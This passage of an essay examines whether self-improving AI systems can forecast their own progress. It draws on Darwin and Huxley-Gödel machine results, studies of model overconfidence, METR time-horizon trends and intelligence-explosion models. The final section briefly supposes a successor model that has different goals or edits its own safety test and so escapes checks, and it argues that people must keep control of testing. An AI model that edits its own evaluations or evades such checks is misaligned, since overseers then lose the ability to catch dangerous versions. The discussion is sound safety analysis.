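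How well a design performs also depends on the model that runs it. When OpenAI's o3-mini replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the version that scored best on SWE-bench beat the original agent by 10 points (33.0% against 23.0%). With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same code beat it by 40.5 points (59.5% against 19.0%). An agent could therefore know every line of its successor's code and still not know which gain to expect.

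In the line that led to the best SWE-bench version, the new versions at rounds 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents, but their descendants later beat all their predecessors. By contrast, the system in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) always modifies the best version so far, using a measure that combines score, cost and running time. If it used score alone, that rule would have passed over both weaker versions. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always modified the latest working version, they got worse results, because one bad change made later improvements harder.

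The two dips are weaker evidence than they look. An agent with a 40% chance of solving each of 60 tasks will score at least four tasks above or below its average of 24 in about one test in three, so a small dip may be bad luck. We also can't tell from a single family tree whether the weaker versions were necessary, because their parents might have produced an even better line without them.

### Scores and descendants

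If weak versions can have strong descendants, a system that picks parents by score may pick badly. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, define the quantity that the system would need to know. They borrow the biologists' word "clade" for a version together with all its descendants, and call the quantity clade-metaproductivity:

CMP(*a*) = E[max *U*(*a*′)]

Here *a*′ ranges over version *a* and all the descendants it has when the search ends, *U* is the share of tasks that a version solves, and E is the average over the ways the search might go.

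A system could know this number without knowing any of the later designs, just as a spectator can expect Kasparov to win without knowing his moves. Wang and colleagues prove that a system with the exact number for every version could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. They assume that only the final version's performance matters, that the system can repeat tests under the same conditions, that each change uses one unit of a fixed budget, and that proofs use none of it. The last assumption removes much of what makes the Gödel machine impractical, and no real system has the exact numbers.

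Wang and colleagues then checked how well a version's score predicts how its descendants will do. After each search, they compared the score used to choose parents with the best score that each version's descendants had reached. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.44 for the method that always modifies the best version and 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel machine. On Polyglot, the figures were 0.27 and 0.38. Even a correlation of 0.44 means that the scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in how well the descendants did.

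Wang and colleagues' own system, the Huxley-Gödel machine, pools the test results of a version and all its descendants, which together form its clade. If a version passed 3 of 10 tests and its descendants passed 30 of 50, its estimate is 33/60, or 55%. The pooled estimate had a correlation of 0.78 with the best descendant's score on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot, even though they left out the branch that contained the best descendant. These correlations give more weight to estimates based on more tests. Without the weights they are 0.51 and 0.87, so the lead on SWE-bench becomes small.

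The better estimate depends on a version's existing descendants. A new version has none, so after its first tests its pooled score is just its own score, which is a poor guide. The system has to produce several branches from a version to find out whether it was worth branching from, so in step 5, as in step 4, it learns the answer by trying.

The pooled estimate helped less in practice than the correlations suggest. All three methods started from an agent that solved 24 of the 60 SWE-bench tasks. The Huxley-Gödel machine's best version solved 34 and the Darwin Gödel machine's solved 32. The third method's best version solved 30, but repeated errors had interrupted its search. The Huxley-Gödel machine had a clearer advantage in computing time, using 517 processor-hours to the Darwin Gödel machine's 1,231, though some of that advantage came from writing and testing versions in parallel.

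### Forecasting the effect of a written change

Some systems from 2026 record a forecast before each test, so researchers can check step 3 against step 4. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had an agent improve the software around OpenAI's GPT-5.4 over ten rounds, using 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. With every edit, the agent listed the tasks it expected the edit to fix and those it might break. The share of tasks solved rose from 69.7% to 77.0%.

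About a third of the fixes the agent predicted actually happened (33.7%), and it predicted about half of the fixes that happened (51.4%). Random guesses would have scored 6.5% and 10.6%. The agent was much worse at predicting damage. Only 11.8% of the tasks it listed as at risk broke, and it had listed only 11.1% of the tasks that did break, both about twice as good as chance. This is probably because the agent writes an edit to fix a failure it has studied, whereas the damage comes from effects it did not have in mind.

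Even a tested change can lose value later. Lin and colleagues added parts of the final software separately to the original version. The new memory notes raised the score by 5.6 points, the new tools by 3.3, and some new control code by 2.2, which adds up to 11.1. The complete software, which also included new instructions, scored only 7.3 points higher than the original, because several parts made the agent repeat the same kind of check. The value of a change therefore depends partly on later changes that the agent has not written yet.

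In *Predict Before You Modify*, Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026) used a separate program to make the forecasts, which their system also improves over time. In their coding experiments, this program reads a draft change and estimates, for each task, the chances that the new version will solve it, fail it or not finish. If the predicted score is lower than the parent's actual score, the agent may use the forecast to revise the draft once. The system then tests the new version regardless of the forecast. In one case, the forecasting program gave every task an 88% chance of going unfinished because the draft had broken the agent's own code, and the agent repaired the code before the test.

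They also measured how much seeing a change's code helps in forecasting its result. The program forecast the results of 15 changes twice, once with the new code and once with only the parent's code and past results. Seeing the new code lowered the forecasting error by only 16%. A better forecaster might learn more from the same code. After the system had improved the forecasting program, that program's error on a fixed set of old changes was between 9% and 24% lower than at the start.

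After 40 rounds, the best versions solved 13.25 percentage points more of 166 new coding tasks than the original agent. Without forecasts or revisions, the gain was 5.42 points. It is not clear that the forecasts caused most of the improvement, however. In a control experiment, the agent took a second look at every draft without a forecast, and this alone raised the average new version's score on ten preliminary tasks from 17.0% to 29.25%, close to the 29.5% that the system with forecasts reached. When the agent revised every draft with a forecast, the score was 36.5%, but there were only five runs of each kind, and the differences in how early good versions appeared could be due to chance.

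### Forecasting one's own success

An agent also has to judge its own abilities, for example when deciding whether to attempt a difficult change. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying it. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling them apart, except in Anthropic's Claude series.

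In a second experiment, each model received nine job offers in a row, and each job paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The researchers chose jobs that the model had an even chance of completing. A model that accepted every job would break even on average, and one with perfect foresight would average 50 cents per offer. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates of its chances of success after failures, and it roughly broke even. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to turn down about half the offers, and its profits rose. All the models made roughly the choices a rational person with the same estimates would make, so their bad decisions came mostly from the estimates.

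Starting work on a task doesn't necessarily help a model judge its chances of success. Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to re-estimate their chances after every action on 499 SWE-bench tasks. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling success from failure after finishing than after their first action.

Some newer models are overconfident too. In *Blind Spots* (2026), researchers asked models to predict their success on two sets of command-line tasks from the descriptions alone. GLM-5.2, the least overconfident model, overestimated its success by 13 percentage points on the easier set and 15 on the harder one. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, overestimated its success by 38 and 41 points. The models lowered their estimates for the harder tasks, but not by enough.

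A steady error of this kind is easy to correct. If a model's estimates are always 15 points too high, a planner can subtract 15, and the system built by Xie and colleagues corrects its forecasting program in this way. But the correction may fail after the model or its tasks change. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, reports that models trained to estimate the chance that they knew the answer to a question did this well, but that their percentages were less reliable on new kinds of task. A new version of an agent has a similar problem, because its record of successes comes from the previous version.

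None of these experiments tested whether a model could predict what further training would do to it. The Darwin and Huxley-Gödel machines and the systems of Lin and Xie left their language models unchanged and edited only the software around them. Forecasts matter more for training, because an agent can test a new tool cheaply, but nobody can test a new model until someone has paid to train it. The closest evidence comes from the small machine-learning programs that Bansal and colleagues used.

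### Planning with odds

A system can decide sensibly how much to spend on changes it cannot yet describe. Suppose that writing and testing a change costs $200, that one change in ten works, and that a working change is worth $5,000. Each round has an expected net value of 0.1 × 5,000 − 200 = $300. A budget for 20 rounds costs $4,000 and should produce about two working changes, with a 12% chance of producing none.

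The Huxley-Gödel machine schedules new versions in a similar way. After *N* tests, it makes a new version if it has no more than *N*^0.6 so far. Anyone can therefore calculate before the search starts that it should have about 55 versions after 800 tests.

To choose which version to modify, the system draws a random number for each one from the range of success rates that its clade's results make plausible, and picks the version with the highest number. A clade that has passed 30 of 60 tests gets draws close to 50%. One that has passed 2 of 5 gets lower draws on average, but they vary much more, so it beats the first about one time in three. The system therefore spends some effort on clades it knows little about. It narrows the ranges as the budget runs out, so the last changes go mostly to the clades with the best records.

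Nobody can work out the 55 designs from the number alone. Each agent in the Darwin Gödel machine bases its proposals on its own test results, which don't exist until it has been built and tested. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) argues that if the outside resources, such as the language model and the tests, stay fixed, an ordinary program could simulate the whole process, including the changes the process makes to itself. But unless that program had a shortcut, it would have to produce the designs one after another to list them.

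The odds that a change will work can shift too. In another control experiment, Zhang and colleagues had the original agent write all the changes, so the agent making the improvements never improved. The gains came quickly at first and then tapered off, so a forecast based on the success rate of the early rounds would have been too high for the later ones. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel machine so that agents can edit how they propose changes. If such a system gets better at finding good changes, its old success rate will underestimate the new one, and it can find this out only by making more changes and counting how many work.

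## Forecasting an intelligence explosion

A self-improving system that gets better at finding improvements may progress faster and faster. The statistician I. J. Good described an extreme case of this in a passage that Thorstad (2024) quotes in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people in every such activity could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Many writers call this event the Singularity.

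Even if Popper's argument shows that nobody can forecast an intelligence explosion, that would not mean one cannot happen. Nobody in 1800 could have forecast nuclear power, but engineers later built it.

### Laws, trends and prophecies

Masrani's contrast between laws and trends goes back to Popper, who held that a trend lasts only as long as certain conditions do. A physicist can predict the temperature of a cooling cup of tea from the law that hot things lose heat to cooler surroundings. But the cooling is only a trend, and it ends if somebody puts the cup in a microwave. Popper thought historicists overlook this because they cannot imagine the conditions changing.

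The American inventor Ray Kurzweil based his forecast of the Singularity largely on exponential curves, which Perone, in *The same old historicism, now on AI*, compares to the historicists' laws of development. Perone objects only to people who claim that the predictions are scientific, not to the predictions themselves. His objection is fair where a forecaster extends a curve without explaining what keeps it going. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to world population growth and found that it would reach infinity on 13 November 2026, when the actual population was a little over eight billion.

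Good's argument does not depend on a curve. Like Malthus's, it contains a conditional, in this case that if each machine can design a better one quickly enough, intelligence will grow explosively. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the condition more explicit in 2014 with an equation that Benthall (2017) examines in *Don't Fear the Reaper*:

d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*

Here *I* is the system's intelligence, *O* is the effort that goes into improving it, and *R* is what Bostrom calls recalcitrance, or how hard the system is to improve. If the system works on itself, *O* rises with *I*. Suppose for simplicity that *O* = *I*. What happens then depends on *R*:

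- If *R* stays at 1, intelligence grows by 1 unit a year when *I* is 1 and by 100 units a year when *I* is 100. This is exponential growth.
- If *R* = 1 + *I*, so that improvements get harder to find, growth is 0.5 units a year when *I* is 1 and 0.99 when *I* is 100. It never exceeds 1 unit a year.
- If *R* = 1/*I*, so that improvements get easier, a system that starts at 1 doubles in six months, doubles again in three, and reaches infinity after a year.

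Bostrom's best-known example is of the last kind. As Thorstad reports it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad calculates that with exponential growth of 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold.

All three conclusions follow from their assumptions, and Popper's argument does not affect them. But the value of *R* depends on how hard it will be to find improvements that nobody has found yet, so any estimate of it is a claim about future knowledge, like Malthus's claim about the food supply. Anyone who asserts that an explosion will happen needs evidence about *R*, and cannot get it by listing those improvements in advance.

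Popper contrasted prophecies, such as "a typhoon is coming", with technological predictions, which tell people what they must do to get a certain result, such as how to build a shelter that a typhoon won't destroy. In *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity*, the philosopher Mark Silcox argues that speculation about the Singularity lies between the two, because people regard the Singularity both as a product of human ingenuity and as a sign of the permanent limits of human reason. This seems right, and many forecasts contain both kinds of claim. Engineers can make technological predictions about how to build a system that improves itself, but describing the world that vastly superior machines would create is prophecy.

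Popper's short argument does not rule out forecasting when an intelligence explosion will begin or how fast it will go. People have to judge such forecasts by the evidence for them, as Farmer and Lafond judged forecasts of cost. Bostrom gave no unit for intelligence, so forecasters use test results.

### One set of results, three forecasts

Forecasters often extend a curve published by METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's staff estimate how long skilled people need for tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, mostly by timing people as they work, and then give the same tasks to AI models. They use the results to calculate each model's time horizon, the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily work for two hours, since models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can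 do.

In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) reported that horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The longest-running of these figures relies on older estimates for the earliest models. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. To reach 2,000 hours, about a year of a person's work, the horizon would have to double about eight and a half times more:

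| Trend fitted to models released since | Doubling time | Horizon reaches one working year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | mid-2030 |
| 2023 | 131 days | end of 2028 |
| 2024 | 89 days | end of 2027 |

The three dates come from one set of results and differ only in where the forecaster starts the trend line. No law of AI progress determines which start is right. Extending the long-run trend at the beginning of 2024 would have underestimated the progress that followed, but extending the recent trend today may overestimate future progress.

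METR fits an exponential curve because it matches the results much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity in a finite time. It rejects an S-shaped curve, which rises and then levels off, because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. But METR's page of current measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data can give very different ceilings. The results so far therefore cannot show whether there is a ceiling or where it would be.

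The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR replaced its 170 tasks with a set of 228, most of them the same, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and that for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The new set had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them. In May 2026 it added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. These tasks can therefore track fewer than two of the eight and a half doublings in the table.

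Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed much of the easier range in 2024 and early 2025, so the time-horizon scale may make recent progress look faster than it was.

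A forecaster can answer Popper's objection to trends by naming the conditions on which a trend depends. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January results, does this by attributing the fast growth to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, when this training uses a sizable share of the computing budget and can no longer expand so quickly. There was little sign of a slowdown by the spring. A chart by Dror Poleg, based on METR's results up to April 2026, gives a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023, almost the same as in January.

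### Errors in both directions

From August to October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It found that since October 2025 the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined index of benchmarks (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Overall, METR estimated that the pace had doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this figure is very uncertain.

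Some well-informed people had expected much less. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt forecast a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's team did not expect a substantial one. If AI did cause 80% of the acceleration, it alone produced a speed-up of roughly 1.7 times. Greenblatt may have meant a somewhat different measure, but his forecast still looks too low.

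The METR figure is also uncertain. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR itself cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

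Other forecasts seem to have been too high. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with OpenAI's records of the real research tasks its AI systems complete. Between June and October 2026, the length of task the systems could finish 80% of the time grew much more slowly than in an extension of METR's curve or in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress.

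Both kinds of error make sense if AI is improving quickly at work that a computer can check and more slowly at work that needs judgement. In November, METR released new measurements using longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. An automated researcher would need this kind of judgement to choose what to work on, since it would have to guess which undiscovered results are worth looking for. A trend in checkable tasks is weak evidence of how soon AI will have that judgement.

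### Models that leave out the ideas

Economists have another way to forecast the speed of progress without naming a discovery. They ask how much improvement researchers have got from a given amount of research in the past, and what would follow if AI systems did the research. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, consider a world in which AI has fully automated AI research while the supply of chips stays fixed. Their forecast depends on four main quantities:

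- how much automation speeds up progress at the beginning;
- *r*, the return to research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles;
- how far software can improve before it reaches its limits;
- how much less each additional researcher contributes when many work at once.

Whether progress speeds up depends largely on the return *r*. If *r* is 2, doubling the total amount of research makes software four times as efficient, so the same chips can run four times as many AI researchers. The next doubling takes twice as much research as the last, but four times as many researchers finish it in half the time. If *r* is 1, there are only twice as many researchers, and the next doubling takes as long as the last. If *r* is 0.5, there are about 1.4 times as many, and each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before.

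Thorstad's main evidence against an explosion is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. After adjusting for inflation, drug companies got more than forty approved drugs for each billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and the industry had to spend far more to keep doubling chip capacity every two years.

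The chip example is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than it seems. Research effort rose eighteenfold, a little more than four doublings, while capacity doubled about 21 times, or roughly five times for each doubling of effort. In the model's terms, *r* was about 5. If research effort had automatically grown in proportion to chip capacity, progress would have accelerated even though each idea took more effort than the last. But chips did not do the research, and Thorstad can fairly answer that nobody has shown that *r* will stay high for AI software while intelligence grows by many orders of magnitude.

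According to Forethought, the research group that published their work, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten years. In a shorter version of the paper, they call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they do not put much faith in the specific numbers.

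This modesty is appropriate because the model requires estimates of things that depend on future ideas. The return *r* is estimated from a record of past research and is a trend in Popper's sense. A new method could raise it, or researchers could run out of good ideas sooner than the record suggests. The distance to the limits is even harder to estimate, since nobody can compare today's software with the best possible software.

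In a METR note (2026), Tom Cunningham and a co-author discuss *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper Cunningham wrote with eight other economists. They think the most uncertain step is the extent to which more capable models would speed up the discovery of better algorithms. They list several reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data, computing power or experiments, but do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming. They conclude that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration, and describe their own quantitative estimates as very loose.

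*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) gives a reason to be careful when extrapolating from early results. It compares an AI agent that helps to optimise an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. A robot that can reach only the lower branches may greatly speed up the harvest on its first day and then have nothing left to do. A forecast based on the first day's figures would be badly wrong unless the robot's reach also increased.

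### Improvement without foresight

A sceptic might accept that such forecasts are possible and still argue that an explosion cannot happen:

1. No system can foresee the content of its own later discoveries.
2. A system can direct its improvement only towards designs that it foresees.
3. So it cannot direct its improvement, and its progress will be too haphazard to accelerate.

The mistake is in step 2. Natural selection produced eyes and brains without foresight. Animals varied, those that saw a little better left more offspring, and the improvements accumulated. Farmers improved wheat by saving seed from the best plants for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. The Darwin Gödel machine also improved without advance knowledge of which changes would work.

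Popper's argument gives little support to sceptics of self-improving AI. It assumes that knowledge grows, and Popper compared its growth by trial and error to natural selection. People have made discoveries that he said nobody could predict, so knowledge can grow without foresight.

Trial and error works much better when partial successes can be detected. A thief opening a lock with six dials of ten digits each may need a million attempts. If each dial clicks when it is in the right position, he needs at most sixty, though he still cannot predict the combination. Tests that detect small gains shorten a self-improving system's search in the same way, as long as good designs can be reached in small steps.

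Progress can also accelerate when a system cannot predict its own discoveries. An improvement that halves the resources each experiment needs lets the system run twice as many, whatever the results.

### The price of poor foresight

A better argument for scepticism is that a system that predicts badly has to test more, and tests take time and money. Suppose a laboratory spends ten days devising a change to a model and twenty days testing it. If AI makes devising changes a hundred times faster, each change still takes 20.1 days, so the laboratory works only about one and a half times as fast as before. If the AI can also predict results well enough to make half of the tests unnecessary, the average falls to 10.1 days, and the laboratory works about three times as fast as it did originally.

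In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, an interview by Walker, David Deutsch says he thinks people expect runaway improvement because they imagine an AI improving its own hardware. That would require science, he says, and the AI could not do its experiments instantly, no matter how fast it thought. The psychologist Steven Pinker agrees and gives the example of clinical trials, which take as long as patients take to get better or worse.

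Deutsch's argument holds for hardware but is weaker for software, where experiments are computations that more computing power can shorten. Training a large model still takes weeks or months, but researchers can try many changes first on small models or test them in parallel. In the work that METR examined at Anthropic, progress sped up even though the computing power used for training did not grow any faster.

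Deutsch also argues that a system must be free to think of anything. Nobody in 1900 would have named the uranium atom as a source of electricity in 2000, yet a machine unable to think of uranium would never have invented nuclear power. He adds that a machine confined to a fixed range of ideas eventually reaches a dead end, even if it progresses in small steps. This is a good reason to expect a narrow self-improving system, such as one that can only adjust its own settings, to stall. It does not show whether or when a system with a wider range would stall.

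Benthall tries to prove that foresight itself is hard to improve. He argues that becoming more intelligent in a domain partly means predicting better in it, so an explosion requires rapid gains in prediction. For a reasoner that starts with some credences and updates them on evidence, he finds only four ways to predict better:

- It can calculate its updates more accurately, but not more accurately than perfectly.
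- It can calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
- It can start from better credences. Benthall thinks a reasoner can't do this intelligently, because its starting credences are by definition what it has not learned from evidence.
- It can get better data. There is no fixed limit to this, but it has to interact with the world to do it.

He concludes that a system cannot improve its predictions much by rewriting its own code and would mainly need faster hardware and better data. He suggests that people worried about AI should pay more attention to who controls data.

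Today's systems may be far from the limit Benthall describes. A program that calculates a thousand times more slowly than its hardware allows can become a thousand times faster before that limit matters. His point about starting credences holds only for an ideal reasoner that has already considered every hypothesis. Real systems improve by thinking, and a system could choose between learning methods as engineers regularly do, by checking which one predicts new data better. It can also produce some of the data it needs most, since every test of a change to its own code provides evidence about the effects of such changes. Benthall admits that his argument is not decisive, and it better supports the claim that self-improvement takes resources than his claim that the barriers are prohibitive.

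In some domains, forecasting further ahead does get steeply harder. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) illustrates this with an object whose position each second is the square of its last position minus 1.9. A forecaster who measures the starting point to within a ten-billionth of a metre can predict the motion for 49 seconds. Measuring it a million times more precisely adds only 25 seconds. Weather behaves similarly, and some researchers expect that local forecasts will never reach beyond about 16 days.

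The paper's other example, chess, is closer to research than weather forecasting is, because the system chooses its own moves. A standard chess program was no more likely to find the best move after examining about a billion positions than after eight million. But as the paper acknowledges, DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned to judge positions by playing against itself, beat that program decisively. The limits of one method are therefore a poor guide to what a system can do if it can look for other methods.

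### Promises about later versions

A developer, or a self-improving system, can make promises about versions that nobody has designed yet if the promises concern the process and not the designs. For example, it can promise that no version will go into use before passing a certain test, or that the process will stop if a version reaches a certain score. These promises have the conditional form that Popper allowed for scientific predictions, and the developer or system can keep them without knowing how later versions will work.

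Guaranteeing how every later version will behave is much harder. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A developer can avoid this obstacle by accepting only designs that come with a proof, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does. But the proof requires a precise definition of harmful behaviour, and a later version may be able to cause a kind of harm that the definition omits because nobody had yet conceived of it.

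A staged check needs less foresight. The developer needs to know only that the test reveals what matters about the current version and that this version cannot do serious harm before the test ends. If the version fails the test, the developer can keep the old one and reconsider.

Some critics of fears about AI catastrophe rely on people having opportunities to step in, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) discusses as the "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument". But small risks add up over any series of checks. If each new version has a 1% chance of being dangerous and passing the test anyway, the chance that at least one such version gets through in 50 rounds is about 39%.

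Checks also become weaker if progress accelerates between them. Suppose a company tests its models every six months while some ability doubles every eight months. The ability then grows by a factor of about 1.7 between tests, or about 2.8 if the pace of progress doubles. The company could instead promise to test after every measured doubling, but it would need a test that still works at the new level. METR's warning about horizons above 16 hours shows how quickly a test can stop working. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

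An AI system's promise is more reliable if someone else can enforce it. Ulysses had his crew keep him tied to the mast because he could not trust his later self to resist the Sirens. An AI system might sincerely promise that its successors will submit to testing, but a successor that has different goals or can edit the test may not keep that promise. People therefore have to keep control of the test and of the decision to continue.

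A threshold that looks clear can turn out to be ambiguous when a model approaches it. Anthropic's policy contains warning thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, concluded from the policy and newer evidence that the company had passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that the company would soon publish its own analysis of its position under the policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The people who wrote the threshold could not describe in advance the models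 it would apply to, so they used general words and now have to decide whether those words fit. But because these models now exist, they can run more tests on them before deciding whether to build the next ones.
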